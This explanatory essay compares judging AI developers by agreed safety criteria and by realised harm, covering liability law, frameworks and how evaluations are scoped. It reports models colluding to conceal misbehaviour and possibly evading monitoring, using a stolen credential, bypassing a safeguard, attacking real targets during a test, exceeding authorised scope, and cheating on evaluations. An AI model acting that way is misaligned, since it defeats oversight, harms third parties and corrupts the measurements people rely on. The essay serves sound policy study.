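# Judging AI developers' safety by agreed criteria or by the harm that occurs

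## Two ways to judge a developer's safety

Managers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have to judge how safely their company trained and released its AI models, and so do auditors, regulators, courts and outside organisations that publish grades. They can do this in broadly two ways. One is to check the developer against agreed criteria, meaning tests, thresholds or duties set before the release. The other is to look at realised harm, meaning the injury, loss or damage that followed it. The two verdicts often match, but a model can pass every test and still hurt someone, or hurt no one even though nobody tested it properly.

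Both methods are much older than AI. Countries license drivers and set speed limits, and they also make careless drivers pay for the injuries they cause. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that aviation, nuclear power and food production also combine rules in advance with payment for harm afterwards.

### Terms and roles

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. Its glossary defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same wording. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area because the consequences would be worse. A safeguard is a measure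 meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

The meaning of "incident" is less settled. The OECD uses "AI incident" for events that directly or indirectly led to actual harm, and "AI hazard" for potentially harmful ones. California's law on the most powerful models, which AGORA (2025) archives as *California SB 53 September 2025*, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or some other harm, but the fourth applies even if no harm results. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The wider usage is more useful because anyone who investigates accidents also wants to know about near misses. Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system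 caused harm or came close to it, so only some incidents involve actual harm.

The developer trains the model and releases it or gives access to it. The deployer uses it in a product or service. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a hospital with a chatbot on its website is a deployer, while a patient who types questions into it at home is a user. One company can fill more than one role. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. Another firm may come between the developer and the deployer, adapting the model or building it into something else. Bengio and colleagues call such a firm a downstream developer.

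The word "deploy" is easy to misread because California and Europe use it differently. Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. In the European sense, a deployer may be a customer who starts using the model a year after its release.

### The case for each standard

The great advantage of criteria is that people can apply them before anyone gets hurt, which matters most where the harm would be enormous. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Nobody wants to wait for such an incident to find out that a developer was careless. Making the developer pay afterwards also works badly at that scale. As van der Merwe and colleagues observe, a court can't collect more money than the company has, so the threat of damages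 stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's means.

With agreed criteria, a developer also knows what others expect of it while it can still act. Criteria also work when victims can't trace their injury. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. A judge who waits for harm will miss this case, but a test can show whether the model assists with such thefts even if the victim never finds out.

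On the other side, people care about harm itself, and a safety test is only a stand-in for measuring it. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that writing a strict rule in advance requires rough agreement on how dangerous AI is, and experts are nowhere near agreement. Making developers pay for harm requires no such consensus, because they will pay little if the optimists are right and a lot if the pessimists are. As noted earlier, though, payments stop rising with the harm when the developer runs out of money or no one can bring a claim. The argument is strong for ordinary injuries, since a victim can recover damages for a failure that no test-writer thought of.

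Harm is also harder to redefine. A company can revise its own threshold when it becomes inconvenient, but it can't as easily dispute that a customer died. Reviewers for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, complained of a "moving goalpost" after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

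Harm can also be redefined, though less easily than agreed criteria. The OECD counts breaches of labour and intellectual property rights as harm. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's piece in Homeland Security Newswire, would start from privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and so would count a chatbot that encourages unhealthy dependence as harmful. Under SB 53, that dependence would not be a critical safety incident. Death, bodily injury and lost money are the hardest harms to redefine.

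### One product, four cases

In an invented example, a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a pharmacy chain uses it to answer customers' questions about medicines. Before release, the developer and a panel of pharmacists agree on a criterion: the model may give a dangerous answer, such as a wrong dose, to no more than five of 1,000 test questions.

| Case | What happens | Verdict by agreed criteria | Verdict by realised harm |
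|---|---|---|---|
| Met, no harm | 3 dangerous answers in the test; no customer comes to harm | The developer did its job | The developer did its job |
| Missed, harm | 20 dangerous answers; the developer releases anyway; a wrong dose puts a customer in hospital | The developer failed | The developer failed |
| Met, harm | 3 dangerous answers; a wrong dose puts a customer in hospital | The developer did its job, though the criterion may need work | The developer failed |
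| Missed, no harm | 20 dangerous answers; the developer releases anyway; no customer comes to harm | The developer failed | Nothing to hold against it |

The two standards lead to the same verdict in the first two cases and to different verdicts in the last two. Even when the verdicts match, the reasons can differ. If the customer in the second case had lost money through a data leak, both judges would still condemn the developer, but for unrelated failures.

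The conflicts don't require unusual luck, because a better model can be more likely to injure someone if it answers many more questions. Suppose that one dangerous answer in a hundred injures somebody, because customers ignore the others or a pharmacist catches them, and that real questions resemble the test questions. The model that passed, with 3 dangerous answers per 1,000, answers 100,000 real questions. It gives about 300 dangerous answers, and the chance that at least one customer gets hurt is about 95%. The model that failed, with 20 per 1,000, answers only 1,000 questions in a small trial. It gives about 20 dangerous answers, and the chance that at least one customer gets hurt is about 18%.

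This is because the criterion limits the rate of dangerous answers, while the number of injuries also depends on how many questions customers ask. Someone judging by harm could divide injuries by questions and rank the two models correctly, but only after enough injuries had occurred.

### Test scores, incidents and injuries

People use "safety outcome" for three different things, and the pharmacy example includes all three. The figure of 3 in 1,000 is a test score. If the model recommends ten times the right dose and a pharmacist notices in time, that is an incident. The customer in hospital has suffered an actual injury, and only that is realised harm.

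The *AI Safety Index* shows how easily the two ways of judging safety can be mixed. The Future of Life Institute describes its "Current Harms" domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of the domain's nine indicators are scores on safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests. Three concern protections: whether safeguards still work after customers retrain the model, whether AI output carries a watermark, and how the company treats users' data. One covers military use. Only one, new in 2026, documents publicly reported safety incidents, and it also grades the company's response to them.

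The Institute quotes a reviewer who called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". It thinks that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates harms such as wrongful deaths and self-harm.

Benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict risk in real use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap." They also find that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks, so it is also hard to judge developers by the harm that occurs.

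### Who does the judging

The company is the first to judge its own safety. Before a release, it normally applies criteria, often from its safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Auditors, who may work inside or outside the company, apply criteria almost by definition, since an audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to standards, policies or procedures.

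Raters such as the Future of Life Institute also mostly apply criteria, but they choose the criteria themselves, and the companies never agreed to them. In the 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The overall grade is the average of the six domain grades, and reviewers weight the indicators within a domain as they see fit. If they weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the record of incidents would make up one fifty-fourth of a company's grade. The Institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful, because it cannot verify them independently.

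Regulators lean towards criteria but also monitor harm. SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than a set amount of computation to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The state can seek civil penalties for violations even if no one has been harmed. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The pharmacy's criterion would fall outside this law because the required framework deals with catastrophic risks, and a wrong dose for one customer is far below that scale.

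In court, a civil claim for damages normally begins with an injury rather than with agreed criteria, and what happens next depends on the rule of liability.

Under negligence, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If they did take reasonable care, the victim bears the loss, according to the entry on *Strict Liability* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law.

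Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm regardless of how much care they took. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting, where the injurer pays even after taking reasonable precautions.

Strict liability is thus close to a pure harm standard, although the victim still has to show that the defendant's activity caused the injury. Negligence combines harm and criteria, because the victim sues over an injury and the court then uses criteria as evidence of what reasonable care required. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts treat a breach of a relevant safety statute as powerful, sometimes conclusive, evidence of negligence, and a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence. Compliance helps the defendant but does not settle the case, unless a legislature has created a safe harbour,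 a rule that protects those who met stated conditions beforehand. In the third pharmacy case, the developer would pay under strict liability but might well not under negligence.

Many disputes end before a verdict. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a wrongful death suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily and died by suicide. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable injury claims end in settlement, which leaves courts few chances to decide what care a developer owes.

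Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule AI developers should face. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for liability, with changes that would make it easier to sue when a model malfunctions. Others favour strict liability for commercial suppliers because they think AI decisions are so opaque that negligence will usually be infeasible to prove, as The ALI Adviser reports in *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

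Weil has a different complaint, which is that courts examine too few of a defendant's choices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all.

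## How criteria are fixed in advance, and how they change

A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care needs a standard to compare its conduct with. For the most capable models, the most detailed standard available is often the developer's own safety framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A key part of such documents is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "if-then commitment", under which the company responds in a stated way if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

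### From a danger to a release decision

The company first chooses which dangers to cover. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most cover two to four domains, usually some of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Few companies explain what they left out, but Cohere says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and models that replicate themselves, because it considers the research on them immature. A company won't set a threshold or write a test for a danger it leaves out, so the omission also affects its decision whether to release a model.

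The next step is threat modelling, or working out how a model could contribute to the harm. Meta, for instance, describes an attacker who uses a model to break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. It says this would require the ability to solve complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. According to Stelling and colleagues, no company publishes how likely or severe it thinks each of its scenarios is.

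The threat model should lead to a threshold. A model reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

Someone then has to test whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is hard. Anthropic (2026) admits that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high, but the company can no longer argue convincingly that it is low. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remain ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

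If the model has crossed the threshold, or the company can't rule it out, stronger safeguards apply. Anthropic's safeguards for this level, called ASL-3, include classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs) and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. They also include vetting for users who need an exemption and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company then assesses the remaining risk, sometimes in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough within a stated scope.

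Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, release it with limits, hold it back or stop training. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues read, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

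Companies rarely use criteria as definite as the pharmacy's limit of five dangerous answers in 1,000 questions. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model.

### Who has agreed to the criteria

An AI company can be the only party to its safety framework, although "agreed criteria" suggests at least two. In that case, the company writes the threshold, runs the test, decides what the result means and can amend the text afterwards. This is the weakest kind of agreement, though employees and customers can still hold the company to what it published.

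Industry agreement does a little more to fix criteria in advance. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks with thresholds, but each company chose its own thresholds. Twelve had published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues assessed them, while six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not.

Some companies also tie their standards to what their competitors do. OpenAI lets itself adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could put Meta's model below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reasonably argues that fixed thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage if others proceed with fewer precautions. But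 under relative standards, the least careful company can loosen the criteria for everybody.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accompanies the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, and is meant to help developers demonstrate compliance (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A company that signs still writes its own framework, but the framework must meet the Code's requirements for managing risk. The company must also review it at least every twelve months, explain how and why it changed, and send each update to the regulator, the EU's AI Office, within five business days (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

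California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but leaves most of the content to them. The legislature defined catastrophic risk, and each developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards for that risk. A developer that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company this requirement covers.

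Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state would seem to have a strong case against a company that promised to stop training at a certain threshold and carried on, but a much weaker one if the company had promised only to "consider" stopping. The developer can also change the promise. If the change is material, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days.

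A legal minimum can lead a company to lower its own standard. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, citing alignment with "regulatory obligations" in its changelog.

The EU Code comes closest to agreement about what a framework should contain. SB 53 fines developers for breaking promises they chose themselves, so it enforces consistency more than any particular level of safety.

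### What the frameworks promise

To find out how much the frameworks commit companies to, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve on 65 weighted criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and a firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The four areas in the table count equally towards the total. The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion.

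| Area | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere came last with 8% overall. The most common gaps were basic ones. Nine companies scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score on safeguards against loss of control was 6%. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

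The large difference between the median and the combined score for governance suggests that companies could improve their governance quickly. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal audits for decades, so AI companies can copy these practices. The low combined score for analysing risk looks harder to raise, because good methods may not exist yet.

These scores measure documents, so a careful company with a thin document will do badly, and a company can get credit for commitments it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. A company could also score well for a threshold set so high that no model ever crosses it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework,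 which came third. The scores are better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of how safe its models are.

### Thresholds that outsiders can check

xAI once had a threshold that almost anyone with access to the model could check. It would deploy a system on condition of "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark for honesty. It was also extremely lenient, since a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would pass. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general commitment to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and Zhu found no explanation from the company.

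Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research leaves far more to judgement. A model crosses it by causing AI progress to start "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An earlier version gave doubling as an example and named 2020 to 2024 as the years for comparison. The new version, whose thresholds Google DeepMind's announcement described as "sharpened", omits the example and the dates, so two people could examine the same laboratory and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

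Putting a number in a threshold isn't enough to fix it in advance. Anthropic sets its own threshold for automated research at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. But AI progress has no standard unit, and Anthropic itself determines when a model has reached the threshold. It also revised the matching threshold in a separate compliance document in June 2026 and again in July.

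### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. At Critical, the company commits to "halt further development" (quoted by Stelling and colleagues). In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply this to a model.

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get the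 full cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI acted when it only suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold, and before any customer had the model. But someone who had read only the framework would have struggled to predict the outcome. "Halt further development" sounds like a long stop, yet OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days after its warning.

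The release may still have been consistent with the framework if OpenAI had adequate safeguards in place by then, though outsiders can't easily tell. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI described in detail the security that a High model needs, but it didn't do the same for a Critical one.

OpenAI treated the next model more strictly. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The problem was alignment, meaning whether a model does what the people in charge of it intend.

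OpenAI released a model that crossed the highest published capability threshold, with restrictions, but withheld a model that fell short on alignment. This may seem odd because OpenAI's published criteria for alignment are vaguer than those for capability. Stelling and colleagues describe them as goals for the model's behaviour without measurable thresholds. A likely explanation is that a company can restrict access to a dangerous skill with filters and vetted accounts, whereas a model that oversteps its instructions might do so for any customer. The decision to withhold the second model may have been good, but because OpenAI had not published a pass mark for alignment, it could have released the model without visibly breaking a promise.

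### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Both Astra decisions applied a framework as it stood, but companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The most disputed example concerns Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The pledge mattered beyond Anthropic because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

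Anthropic started to soften its pledge to pause well before February 2026, the date that news coverage such as Firstpost's gave for its removal. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced the general promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards weren't ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause the training of a model at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, until that security was in place.

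Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that too. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the overhaul. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, which made it hard to persuade others that a model was dangerous. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the regulation it had hoped for was slow to arrive. And one company might be unable to provide the protections required at higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report on the security of model weights, which describes protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

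These reasons rest on the argument that risk to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence over how AI develops. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds risk reports every three to six months and a published roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments".

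The argument assumes that competitors would carry on if one company paused, but a pause might also alarm governments or embarrass rivals into following. It also assumes that the company that keeps developing is more careful than those that would overtake it, which every developer can believe about itself. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything, and see little reason for others to make such a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers made a similar complaint about four companies, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long advocated aggressive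 action on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel shares those concerns.

In Anthropic's defence, the pledge was always conditional. Version 2.2 of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "would be small". Anyone who read the whole policy could have known this, but most people heard about a promise to pause, and Anthropic benefited from the resulting trust.

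### Learning or lowering the bar

Developers have to change their criteria as they learn, because tests that are never revised soon become useless. A change lowers the standard if it means the company accepts more risk. In the pharmacy example, one dangerous answer in a hundred injured somebody. If better data put the figure at one in two hundred, the developer could raise its limit from five dangerous answers per 1,000 to ten without increasing the expected number of injuries per question. If it raised the limit without such data, because a rival pharmacy chain tolerates ten, customers would face twice the risk.

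Nobody can apply this test properly to the real frameworks, because no company that Stelling and colleagues studied states the risk it accepts as a combination of probability and severity. Outsiders have to look for indirect signs instead.

The timing of a change to the criteria can suggest why a company made it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and in August it published a final framework without the specific capability thresholds. This doesn't prove a motive, but if xAI had found a flaw in its thresholds, it could have explained the flaw and replaced them. Anthropic did better. It explained its changes at length and made them before reaching the levels whose requirements it thought it couldn't meet.

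The stated reason for a change also matters. Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds concerns measurement, and it supports better tests or wider safety margins. Competition is a different kind of reason, because a model is no less dangerous when a rival has one too. Anthropic may be right that pausing on its own would do more harm than good. Judged by agreed criteria, though, it has lowered its standard, because it now promises less protection than before at the same level of danger.

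Anthropic's own history also gives some support to firm commitments. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers because the old policy required it to comply with the ASL-3 standard. It hopes that public goals will create the same pressure, though a company can miss a goal more easily than it can break a requirement.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions at seven companies. Among existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, the new and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the losses. Counting also treats a promise to pause the same as a promise to hold a meeting, so it can't settle whether the frameworks as a whole got weaker.

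The findings on disclosure are more useful. Zhu checked whether a reader of the company's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. In 64% of cases the reader would not, though in about half of those the company had named the general kind of commitment involved. Companies failed to disclose the specific change for 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones, but the difference almost disappears if naming the general kind counts as disclosure. Zhu was the only human coder and used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and the reliability checks, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

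Disclosing that a rule was weakened doesn't show that the change reflects something the developer learned. In April 2026 Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and stated this plainly in its changelog. Readers still had to judge whether Meta's safeguards had improved enough to justify the weaker rule.

Developers are still revising their policies. Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing every edit. It had not published one for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu traced the commitments in the first of the four and found 56 unchanged, four weaker and one new. Google DeepMind's revision that April, by contrast, strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. xAI revised its framework in June and Naver in July.

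Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to their frameworks and state whether it makes the rules stricter or weaker, since SB 53 calls only for a justification and the EU Code only for an account of how and why the framework changed. This would make it harder to hide a weaker rule, but it wouldn't show whether the company now accepts more risk. To show that, a developer could test its newest model against both the old and new thresholds and publish the results.

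## How the scope of an evaluation is set

Someone has to decide which system to test, for which harms and under what conditions. These choices make up the scope of the evaluation, and they can change the verdict even if everyone agrees on the threshold for failure.

### The system and the harms

Evaluators can test the bare model, the model with its safeguards, a finished product such as ChatGPT, or an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by itself with tools such as a web browser. The developer largely decides which of these they test because it controls access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it the finished model and a "railfree" version, according to METR (2026). OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem.

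The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a model's hacking skills with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. AISI wants to know what a capable human attacker could get out of the model, and it acknowledges that the public doesn't get models with the classifiers off.

The evaluator then decides how much computation the model may use. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field appears to advance. A model that fails a task within the evaluator's limit may therefore be able to do it with more computation.

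Evaluators also choose which harms to look for, often with the developer's safety framework in mind. METR considered whether Sol could fully automate AI research and whether it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concentrated on capability rather than alignment because it thinks limited capability does more than alignment to keep current models from escaping human control. A clean result would not have been evidence that Sol gives safe medical advice.

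### Users, attackers and surroundings

An evaluator has to make assumptions about who will use the model and what they want. AISI assumes a skilled attacker in its hacking tests. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office settings, where the model might make an unauthorised transaction or lose data while working for someone who means no harm. A model that does well in those settings could still be very useful to an attacker.

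Whoever builds the test environment decides how closely it resembles the real world. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The task was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

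The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff to notice an intruder. AISI had turned off one Windows defence because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the network used no cloud services, which is unusual today. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI had meant them to break in from outside first, so this part of the test's scope was accidental.

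Developer and evaluator can also misunderstand each other about the scope, and a limit that the evaluator never writes down is hardly an agreed criterion. In a cyber test that AISI ran in July 2026, the instructions named the simulated networks to attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI. AISI also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. It intended them to attack only the simulation, but it hadn't told them to avoid the internet, and some targeted real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports ambiguities in how each side expected such evaluations to run.

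### The period, including use before release

An evaluator tests a model at one point in time and must decide how long the conclusions apply. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves out of human control. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked that the new model still fitted that description. This approach avoids a full evaluation of every small update, but it relies heavily on how evaluators define "incremental".

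The period also needs a starting date, and the day of release is often too late. By then, a company's own staff may already be using the model for real work and giving it access to the company's systems. OpenAI monitored its internal use of Sol and shared with METR the incidents it found. In some, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, since the same monitoring might catch something worse. But it warned that later models might learn to evade the monitoring. It said an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

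OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. It recorded 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one case Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it altered a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. A model that did these things outside a simulation could harm the company or its customers before anyone outside the company had access to it. A duty that begins only with deployment, as California defines it, would begin too late to prevent this.

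### How to score a model that cheats

The evaluator also has to decide what to do with results that don't fit the scoring plan. METR's evaluation of Sol shows how much that decision can matter.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. It uses the results to estimate the model's "time horizon". A time horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours.

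Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
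|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's normal rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Each rule has a problem. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with long projects it never carried out. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

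The best rule depends on the harm being assessed. An evaluator worried about automated research should not give Sol credit for finding an answer key, but one worried about hacking might well count it as a skill.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

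OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also says that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Sol isn't the only model that cheats. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises and found that all of them tried to cheat, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that cheating may make a model seem to have a capability it lacks.

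### The four parts of a safety case

A safety case combines these choices into a single argument about whether a system is safe enough. The developer normally writes it, an independent party reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator uses it to decide. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts.

The objectives define "safe enough". In one illustration, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are the developer's reasons for believing that the system meets the objectives. A developer might argue that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model can be trusted not to try. The evidence supports those arguments and can include test results, expert judgements and records of how the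 company works.

The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds. It describes the system, its safeguards and who can get access. It also lists any expiry date, assumptions and excluded uses, and specifies which later changes the case already allows for and which require a new case.

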